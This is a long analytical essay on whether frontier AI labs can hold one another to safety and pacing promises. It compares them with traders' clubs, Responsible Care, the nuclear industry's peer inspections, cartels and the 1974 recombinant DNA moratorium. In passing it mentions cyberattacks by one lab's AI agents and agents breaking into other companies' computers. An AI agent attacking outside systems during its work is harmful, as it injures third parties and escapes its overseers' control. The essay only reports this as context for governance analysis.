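The private system may also have served insiders better than outsiders. IDEX Online reported that when the Israeli firm Zvi Gal Diamonds went bankrupt, other traders quickly settled their claims against it, while its bank had to go to court. A club of labs might likewise settle its members' grievances while neglecting the public, who would have no contract like the bank's loan agreement to enforce in court.

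Courts probably mattered little to everyday dealings in either trade, but considerably more when the gain from cheating was large or a firm was about to leave.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' closest equivalent to these clubs is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists those four plus Amazon and Meta as members. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. That description fits American labs, but Felstead's list does not include the French company Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

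Members develop safety practices together, speak jointly on policy and support the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public, so outsiders can't tell how much a member would lose if the others stopped sharing with it.

It is also not publicly clear how a member could lose its place. The Forum may have a removal procedure in its internal rules, as most membership bodies do. Thomas, who wants to turn the Forum into a regulator, points out that it lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight, but does not mention any power to expel members. Anthropic was still a member two months after it dropped its promise to pause development. Although Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than secretly breaking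 it, this suggests that membership does not depend on keeping that kind of promise.

Exclusion would probably embarrass a leading lab and inconvenience it modestly. The lab would lose some warnings about attacks, some safety research and its say in the Forum's recommendations. It could replace much of this with its own security staff, published research and private arrangements with individual rivals. It would keep its models, chips, engineers and customers. xAI develops frontier models without being a member. The loss seems small compared with the profit from releasing a major model several months early.

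A smaller lab might lose more from expulsion, especially if it relied on other members for safety expertise. For any lab, the greater harm might be to its reputation, as it was for cotton merchants. Customers have found it hard to judge disputes over labs' safety frameworks, and they could more easily act on a verdict from five competitors who understand the technology. But Rapaport's case suggests that buyers would act on it only if they objected to the offence, and few would object to a lab developing its models too quickly.

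The Forum could give members more to lose from expulsion by offering them more benefits. Felstead suggests that labs could test one another's models, pool computing power for safety work and build shared models for evaluation. Pooled computing power would matter most to labs with little of their own, so the threat of losing it would do least to restrain the leading labs.

Thomas would have Congress require every large AI company to join a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which can bar American brokerage firms from the business. A lab that lost its membership would then lose its whole business, and it could not get an equivalent membership elsewhere. However, the threat would depend on the state's power, so this would no longer be self-enforcement.

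### Suppliers with more to withhold

Some of the strongest pressure on diamond and cotton traders came from companies that supplied them with diamonds or credit. In February 2018 De Beers stopped selling to Gitanjali Gems, whose head denied allegations that he had helped defraud an Indian bank of billions. De Beers could do this without a vote among Gitanjali's rivals. National Jeweler's *De Beers Will No Longer Sell Diamonds to Gitanjali* (2018) reports that the company's only explanation was that its buyers must meet financial and ethical standards. In cotton, each merchant except the largest typically relied on one of three banks to finance more than 85 per cent of its operations. The banks asked about a merchant's reputation before lending and set the interest rate accordingly.

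AI labs also depend on a few suppliers. The table gives a rough judgement of what four kinds of club could withhold from a lab.

| What the club controls | Why a lab would miss it | Why the threat might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A lab cannot train a frontier model without them, and few companies design them | Some labs design their own, and the sellers would lose a large customer |
| Cloud capacity | New data centres take a long time to build | The main providers compete with some labs and invest in others |
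| Insurance | Investors or corporate customers might insist on it | A rich lab can bear ordinary losses itself, and insurers cannot cover a catastrophe |
| Early reports of software vulnerabilities | A lab that hears late is exposed to attack for longer | Its users would be exposed too |

Chips and cloud capacity are by far the most valuable things a lab could be denied. A lab that lost its supply of new chips would soon fall behind, while losing its place in the Forum might hardly affect it. But a chipmaker profits from the race between labs, so it has little reason to turn away a customer for going too fast. The White House Accord, which Nvidia signed, has no provision for refusing to supply a lab that breaks its commitments. An agreement among chipmakers or cloud companies to cut off a lab could also be an illegal group boycott.

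Insurance is easier to withdraw, since an insurer that expects large claims already has a reason to refuse cover. Thomas gives some reasons to doubt how effective insurance would be. Cyber-insurers have recently persuaded companies to adopt basic precautions, such as installing updates promptly, but only after decades of failure. The entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. The nuclear industry also still needed a government regulator and a peer body of its own. Insurers might therefore get careless labs to adopt ordinary safeguards, but they would struggle to price a risk that could bankrupt them.

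### How large the club should be

A club of the three or four most careful labs could set strict standards and expel a member that fell short, because it would not be trying to cover the whole industry. But the members' strongest competitors might be outside the club, and they could take business from members that held back a release. An expelled lab could do the same. Each additional rule would make leaving more attractive.

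A club that included every serious developer would remove most of that disadvantage, but its members would hesitate to expel anyone. If the club existed to keep all frontier labs under the same limits, each expulsion would free a capable lab from them. A leading lab could therefore threaten to leave when the others criticised it, and the club might weaken its standards to keep everyone in.

The diamond and cotton clubs largely avoided this dilemma because their trades had many small firms. Expelling one dealer out of 2,000 did not noticeably reduce the New York club's share of the trade, and others were waiting to take his place. If the Forum expelled one lab, it would lose a sixth of its listed members and possibly a much larger share of the world's most advanced AI development, and no equally capable labs are waiting to join.

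Thomas expects a compulsory AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000. He argues that overseers could watch a dozen labs much more closely, whereas the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid among thousands of brokers. A small membership makes breaches easier to find, but it also gives each lab more political influence and makes it harder for the others to do without any one of them. Thomas therefore wants independent directors and a government agency willing to step in.

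Suspension would reduce the difficulty somewhat, because the Forum would not have to expel a dangerous competitor altogether. It could admit every developer that meets a basic standard and send all of them urgent security warnings, but reserve joint research and shared computing power for members whose evaluators report that they are keeping their promises. A lab that broke a promise would lose those extra benefits until it had put things right, much as a bankrupt cotton merchant had to repay his fellow members in full before they would readmit him. But the extra benefits would have to be worth more to the lab than breaking the promise, and nothing the Forum is publicly known to offer is worth nearly as much as a lead in the race.

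## Peer inspection in the chemical and nuclear industries

A company that could do without its industry body may still need its rivals to be careful, because after a gas leak or a reactor accident the public, insurers and legislators may turn against the whole industry, including firms with safe plants. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each founded a safety programme after such a disaster. The two programmes are the closest precedents for the labs' pledges, but they worked very differently.

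### How one firm's accident harms the others

Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell the careful ones from the careless. Management scholars call this a reputation commons, after the common pasture that any farmer can ruin by overgrazing. For example, the US government could not determine which firms had contributed to the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up (Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

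Barnett and King measured this shared harm in the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They identified 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone at a chemical plant or refinery, and measured the effect of these accidents on the share prices of other firms with chemical operations over the next five days.

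Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their share value. Between Bhopal and 1989, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. After the industry launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, the loss was negligible. Share prices move for many other reasons, and the analysis explains only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation, so these figures are rough averages.

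The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent of its value on average, not much more than the 1.1 per cent its rivals lost in the years after Bhopal. In an industry of ten firms worth $1,000 million each, an accident would therefore cost the firm responsible $14 million and the other nine $11 million each, or $113 million in all. A $30 million safety system that prevented one accident would save the industry a net $83 million, but no firm would install it alone to save itself $14 million.

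A shared reputation therefore gives each firm a reason to inspect its competitors and press them to improve. But inspections cost money, and each firm would prefer the others to pay, so the problem of second-order free-riding remains.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe.

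*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's first decade. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

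Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for this. One of its board members called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings where well-run firms could advise and embarrass the others.

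### Why dirtier firms joined

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which American plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

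Large, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members. The theory of a shared reputation predicts this, because these firms had the most to lose if the industry's reputation was bad. But firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, as were firms in the dirtiest branches of the industry.

A dirty firm had more to gain from membership. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it could point to the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Outsiders could not easily check whether it did, and the association would not expel it. Some dirty firms may also have joined to learn from cleaner ones.

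Comparing Responsible Care with other programmes suggests that the threat of expulsion affects who joins. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports a study by Lenox and Nash from the same year, which covered four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting more polluting firms had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, not a proven one, since the four programmes are in different industries and differ in many other ways.

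The labs' Frontier Model Forum is not known to have expelled a member either. A lab with weak safety practices might therefore want to join for the same reasons as a polluting chemical firm. Customers and officials might take membership as a sign that the lab is careful, and the lab could carry on without changing its practices.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. King and Lenox scored each firm's emissions relative to similar plants, and members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members', on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 across firms. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2.

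When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record at other times, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this test relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it might have made anyway.

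Such comparisons can mislead because firms that join may differ from those that do not in ways the data do not show. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains a way around this. A firm joins as a whole, but each of its plants pollutes separately. If local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the company, but nothing changes directly at its plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate how membership affects pollution at the Louisiana plant. The method assumes that the company does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

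The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The draft found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. Both papers found that the programme did not reduce pollution, but the size of any increase is uncertain.

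King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a firm worse because outsiders put less pressure on it once it has joined, so it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up. Economists call this moral hazard. Insured people, for example, may take less care.

### What outside auditors changed

Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the association, answered the critics in 2002. He said a modern management system had replaced the old codes and the association had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

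The association also announced that year that independent auditors would have to certify every member (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). By then, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of what the original programme had required, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so membership on the old terms no longer distinguished a firm from its competitors. Certification began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass audits at their headquarters and a sample of their plants, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

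The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. They do not require emissions to fall below any particular level. The White House Accord's external auditors will likewise check a lab's controls, not whether its models are safe enough to release.

Vidovic and her colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010. In preliminary results, members' emissions fell relative to those of non-members after certification began, though members still polluted more. But emissions were already falling in both groups, and certification did not significantly change how fast members' emissions fell relative to non-members', so it is hard to credit the auditors with the improvement. The researchers also counted a firm as a certified member only if it had obtained the certificate, and leaving out firms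 that avoided the audit may have made the results look better.

Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents, even before certification. Accidents in the American chemical industry cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Their published 2013 study found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or roughly two thirds. Their study of pollution, which covered almost the same period, found that membership increased pollution.

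The difference makes sense if members cared mainly about their shared reputation. An explosion makes the news and hurts every firm in the industry, but few people notice if a plant's routine emissions fall too slowly. Firms therefore had a stronger reason to press one another about accidents.

Public relations probably helped too. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced the harm an accident did to other firms mainly when it happened at a member's plant, which fits the idea that the public had learned more about members. Firms outside the programme benefited from this reduction as much as members did, without paying for it.

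Labs that share a reputation might behave similarly. They would have good reason to stop one another's agents from breaking into other companies' computers, because such attacks make headlines, but less reason to object when a rival develops its models faster than it promised, because the public wouldn't notice unless something went wrong.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators approved no new American nuclear plants for more than thirty years. Utilities that already owned reactors feared that another accident could close them too, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*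 (1994), from this idea.

Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, a little over fifty in all. Rees describes a system of inspection much stricter than anything in the early Responsible Care programme:

1. A team visits each plant every year or two and stays for about two weeks. It includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch operators at work and look for bad habits as well as faulty equipment.
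2. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. The utility replies with a list of what it will fix, and the next team checks whether it has done so.
3. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.
4. Once a year, the chief executives of all the utilities meet in private, and INPO's president presents the latest ratings, naming each utility. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among peers who know that its next accident could ruin them too.
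5. If a utility still does not improve, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

INPO does not publish the ratings or its inspection reports. Rees thought this confidentiality helped inspectors and plant staff speak frankly. Many of INPO's managers had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its exacting standards to INPO, so plant operators took their judgements seriously.

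A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, pays for damage to a plant and for replacement electricity while the plant is out of service. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting their premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, they also share the cost of one another's accidents.

Safety improved a great deal. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed to this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a programme's effects are difficult to identify when almost every firm in an industry adopts it at the same time. There were no American utilities outside INPO to compare with its members, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its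 rules after 1979.

### Peach Bottom

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what peer pressure could do and where it failed. INPO's inspectors found serious weaknesses there in the early and mid-1980s, and INPO repeatedly raised them with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, which promised to improve but changed little.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric drew up a recovery plan. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment in which he blamed its senior management for the plant's condition and called the recovery plan inadequate. Within months, the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The plant began to restart in 1989.

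So for years a company could ignore private criticism and poor ratings as long as its plant kept earning money. The shutdown stopped the earnings, and the owner could not expect to reopen without convincing the regulator that it had changed. The commission also fined the company $1.25 million, far less than it lost by being without the plant for two years. A lab that had to withdraw its best model would likewise lose far more than it would pay in a fine under California's law.

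But the commission was only partly responsible for the change in the company's management. Its inspectors had been visiting Peach Bottom for years without forcing one. INPO's assessment came from people who ran similar plants, so the board could not dismiss it as the view of officials who did not understand the business.

### Whether INPO needed the regulator

King and Lenox attribute much of INPO's success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO risked losing its licence to operate. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in its success.

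Responsible Care had no such backing. Chemical firms had to obey environmental law, but no agency would close a plant because its owner had neglected the industry's codes.

But a regulator was not enough by itself. The commission already oversaw nuclear safety in 1979, and Thomas notes that the utilities created INPO only after direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. INPO sent people who knew how to run a plant, and they could press a utility to do better than the legal minimum.

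The two industries also differed in ways unrelated to the regulator. Most utilities at the time were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers study their plants. There were also far fewer utilities than chemical firms. Two cases are too few to show exactly how much each difference mattered, but Peach Bottom is fairly strong evidence that ratings and embarrassment alone could not make a determined laggard improve.

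King later drew a similar lesson from other industries. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says effective programmes rely on campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often use third parties to check compliance. If so, a government might strengthen the labs' promises without writing detailed rules, as long as the labs believed it would act on a bad report.

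### Where the labs stand

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 130 to 160 members, and many more firms outside | A little over fifty, with none outside | Five labs signed the Accord; Mistral and the Chinese developers did not |
| Inspection | Firms assessed themselves | Teams that included staff from other utilities | Outside evaluators at some labs, and external auditors due by the end of the month |
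| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association never used | A poor rating before fellow chief executives, higher premiums, or a report to the regulator | None agreed |
| Shared loss | About 1.1 per cent of share value per accident after Bhopal | A halt to new plants, and a share of one another's insured losses | Probably large, but nobody has measured it |
| State backing | Environmental law, but no support for the codes | A regulator that could close a plant | Fines in California and Europe, but no federal regulator that licenses models |

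The small number of labs is an advantage. In the earlier example with ten firms, the offender bore 12 per cent of the industry's total loss from its accident. With five firms it would bear 24 per cent, so it would have more reason to be careful even without pressure from the others.

It is harder to judge whether the labs would share the losses from one lab's accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the labs' collective reputation as one reason they face a collective action problem. One lab's accident does seem able to affect another, since Amodei cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents when he proposed that all the labs slow down. But a lab might win many customers after a rival's accident if they thought its own models were safer, whereas a nuclear utility could not win customers from the owner of Three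 Mile Island. Only an accident that made people distrust advanced AI in general would give the labs the same interest in one another's safety that nuclear utilities have.

The labs have recently made the most progress on inspection, with embedded evaluators and the auditors that the Accord requires. They could hardly lend engineers to inspect one another, as INPO's members do, because those engineers would see valuable research. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they report to the lab they inspect and, in some cases, to the public. INPO's ratings were comparable across plants, and every chief executive heard all of them. The Accord's signatories already plan to meet regularly, so they could ask their auditors to rate every lab on the same scale and present the ratings at those meetings. The ratings would reveal much less than a full report.

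A poor rating might embarrass a lab's chief executive, but the labs have not agreed on a penalty to follow it, and no American agency is prepared to close a lab as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom. The labs' rivalry also makes a penalty more necessary than it was for utilities. Trout describes a race for market share in which a lab that holds back may not survive.

### Insurance as a substitute for the missing penalty

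Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that insurers could supply some of this discipline. An insurer can inspect a firm, charge it more if it is careless, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover it. Insurance also creates moral hazard, so it makes the public safer only if these measures reduce risk more than the moral hazard increases it. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect and expects it to be greatest for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, since customers do least to deter these.

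He prefers an arrangement like the nuclear utilities' insurer. A single specialised company, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would insure a few major AI developers against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

Suppose five labs own such an insurer in equal shares. If one of them causes an insured loss of $10 billion, each lab pays $2 billion. The other four therefore have a financial reason to inspect that lab beforehand, whether or not the public would blame them for its accident. But the lab that causes the loss also pays $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so it has less reason to be careful. The arrangement improves safety only if the insurer can discover which labs are careless and charge them more. The utilities' insurer could rely on INPO's inspections for this, and an AI insurer would need something similar.

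Critics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged firms to comply superficially and hide information. A monopoly insurer would have no competitor to undercut, but it would still have to price disasters that have never happened, and a lab that thought its premium was too high might go uninsured.

Trout does not expect the labs to create this insurer on their own. He recommends that the government require them to buy the insurance and forbid them to use a pure captive, an insurer that a single company owns to cover its own risks. The labs would then have a financial reason to police one another, but that reason would depend on a legal duty to insure. Without that duty, the lab most in need of inspection could refuse to join.

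## Joint restraint: cartels, a research moratorium and outsiders

Labs that agreed to slow down together would each have to give up something profitable, whereas a nuclear utility could let its rivals inspect its plants and still sell as much electricity as it could generate. Members of a price-fixing cartel face a similar problem, since any of them can earn more by secretly selling extra while the others hold back. Price-fixing is now illegal in most large economies, so members can't ask a court to enforce the agreement and must do it themselves. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, which provide a large body of evidence on how competitors hold one another to agreements.

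Pacing is harder to sustain than a cartel in one respect. A cartel's members profit at once from higher prices, whereas labs that slowed down would give up improvements that customers would have paid for, in return for a lower risk of disaster. But cartel members have to hide from the authorities, while labs could pace openly if antitrust law let them.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares the results of many earlier studies. Cartels lasted an average of 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. In case studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries, the mean duration was 14 years and the median was six. The De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted about a century before its first breakdown, raised the mean.

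For a later study, Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, collected details of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, in products such as vitamins, citric acid and steel. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and the range was from one year to 29. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less. Brazilian cartels broke up sooner. Among the 120 that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022, the average was four years and about a fifth lasted less than three months, according to *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?*

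The authorities caught all 81 international cartels and all the Brazilian ones, but they may never notice a cartel that falls apart after a few weeks. Their average durations therefore probably overstate how long a new agreement between rivals would last. They do show that competitors can sometimes restrain themselves for years without a court to enforce their agreement.

A pacing agreement might not need to last as long as a typical convicted cartel. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for safety work. If labs slowed to half speed, the agreement would have to last two years to gain one extra year, and four years to gain two.

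### Why cartels break up

The table shows why the cartels in several of these samples ended. The categories differ between studies, and some cartels in the second row appear under more than one cause.

| Cartels studied | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | War, government action or another outside shock | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, 1819–1964 (two samples) | 44% and 59% | 26% and 41% | 30% and none | Not counted separately |
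| International, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% | 50% | Counted as an outside shock |
| International, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| Case studies of 19 industries | Cheating under 10%, disagreement about 25% | Just over a third | About 15% | A little over 10% |
| Convicted since 1990 | 7% (cheating only) | 9% | Not listed | 81%, including 21% in which a member confessed in return for amnesty |

In studies that counted cheating as a separate cause of collapse, it ended fewer than one cartel in ten. Members often cheated, but the others usually tolerated it. They had more trouble agreeing on prices and market shares when conditions changed. Labs would face the same difficulty whenever a new method or competitor made the agreed pace look unfair to one of them.

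Prosecution looks overwhelmingly important in the last row partly because that sample includes only cartels the authorities caught. Some of those cartels were already failing before anyone confessed. In the candle-wax cartel, Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency in March 2005, a month after the members met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. Levenstein and Suslow therefore treat an application for amnesty as a member's decision to leave.

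They then estimated how various features of a cartel affected its hazard, here the yearly chance that it would break up from within:

- **Compensation.** A third of the cartels had agreed beforehand how a member that sold more than its share would make it up to the others. Their hazard was about a seventh of that of other cartels.
- **A trade association.** When an association helped to run the cartel, the hazard was about a fifth as high. But the authorities were two and a half times as likely to break up such a cartel, probably because it was more visible and left more records.
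- **Retaliation.** In 19 per cent of the cartels, members had punished a suspected cheat. Their hazard was about four times as high.
- **A member in financial trouble.** If one member did not earn enough to pay the interest on its debts, the hazard was more than three times as high.

The number of members had no detectable effect, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement among five or six labs.

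The vitamin A cartel had a typical compensation scheme. A producer that was selling more than its quota had to slow down so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from them to make up their shortfall. Labs could adopt a similar rule, under which a lab that exceeded its limit on computing power in one quarter would get a lower limit in the next.

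The finding on retaliation need not contradict the earlier calculations, in which labs keep a promise because they fear a race. Almost every cartel in the sample relied on the threat of retaliation, but only a minority carried it out. Those that did were often already divided over what the agreement should be, so retaliation may have been more a result of failure than a cause.

The estimate for compensation is probably too favourable. Levenstein and Suslow counted a cartel as having a compensation scheme if it ever used one, and a cartel that lasted 20 years had much longer to adopt one than a cartel that lasted two. This bias cannot explain the result for retaliation, since long-lived cartels also had more time to punish someone.

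Impatience also appears to make cartels less stable, as the theory predicts. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, finds that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. For the 81 international cartels, market interest rates had no detectable effect, but breakups were more likely when a member was in financial distress. A lab that is running out of money may therefore be a less reliable partner than its managers' intentions suggest.

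About four fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some European cartels sent theirs to Fides, a Zurich company that added them up and returned only the totals. A firm that knew its own sales and the industry's total could work out whether its share had fallen, without seeing any rival's accounts. An evaluator could likewise add up the computing power that each lab uses for training and return only the total, although the labs could not tell from it which of them had exceeded its limit.

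### How sugar refiners dealt with suspected cheats

American sugar refiners went further and discussed suspected breaches face to face. Nearly all the country's cane refiners belonged to the Sugar Institute, which operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against many of its practices in 1936. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, draws on detailed notes of the Institute's weekly meetings. Members agreed to standard terms of business, which made secret discounts easier to spot, but the Institute did not fix prices or output.

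No set of rules could cover everything, and refiners found ways to favour customers that the original agreement had not mentioned. The members responded by writing new rules. They also used the meetings to settle what ambiguous rules meant and to explain unusual plans in advance, so that rivals would not mistake the plans for cheating.

If one refiner accused another, the Institute acted as a kind of court. The accused could dispute the facts or argue that they did not support the accusation. Refiners did cheat, but according to Levenstein and Suslow, the others outside the South either ignored the breach or matched it, for example by offering the same discount, rather than abandoning the agreement. The railways of the Joint Executive Committee, by contrast, had often resorted to price wars.

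Bromine producers were similarly restrained. After they agreed internationally to fix prices, a producer that broke the agreement usually paid another member a negotiated amount.

Such hearings would suit a pacing agreement because the evidence will often be unclear, as it was when METR tried to measure how much Anthropic had sped up. A lab with a suspicious result could explain it at one of the Accord's regular meetings before its rivals reacted.

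Matching a breach would be harder for labs than it was for refiners. If one lab used 10 per cent more computing power than the agreement allowed, each of the others could do the same, which would cancel the cheater's advantage and leave most of the limit in place. But a large training run takes weeks or months, whereas a refiner could match a discount the same day. Matching discounts also only made sugar cheaper, while each round of matching among labs would make AI development faster and more dangerous.

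### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments they worried were dangerous. Their pause is closer in purpose to what the labs have proposed, and it began when one student decided to hold back alone.

At a summer course in 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, mentioned her plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher on the course, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz had her own doubts about genetic engineering and told him she would not go on with the experiment (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

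Others developed the technique further. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer later patented the method, and many histories give Mertz only a small part. She lost credit to colleagues because she held back alone, much as a lab that slowed down alone would lose customers to rivals.

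In July 1974, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, researchers had never before chosen to suspend experiments in a new field of science.

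The full pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biology, issued those guidelines in July 1976. An NIH committee revised them as evidence about the risks came in, and by the early 1980s little central oversight remained.

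### Why biologists complied

Several features of the pause made it easy to accept, though nobody measured the scientists' motives. It covered two kinds of experiment and left biologists free to do almost everything else. Some of the scientists who proposed it could have done the forbidden work themselves, so a colleague who complied was not simply leaving the field to them. The letter also called for a conference early the next year, so nobody was giving up the experiments indefinitely.

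The moratorium seems to have held despite its known end date, which in theory tempts each party to break an agreement early. Presumably most biologists valued their colleagues' respect more than a few months' head start. Most of them also worked at universities and relied on public grants. A researcher who ignored the pause risked losing the goodwill of the people who reviewed those grants, and the 1976 guidelines made compliance a condition of NIH funding.

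Commercial interest grew even during the pause. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The university argued that owning the patent would help it ensure that others used the technique safely, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

The rules came under more strain once a valuable product was in sight. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976, and several teams raced to clone the insulin gene. During that race, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team did so even though the NIH funded much of the university's research and could have withdrawn the money.

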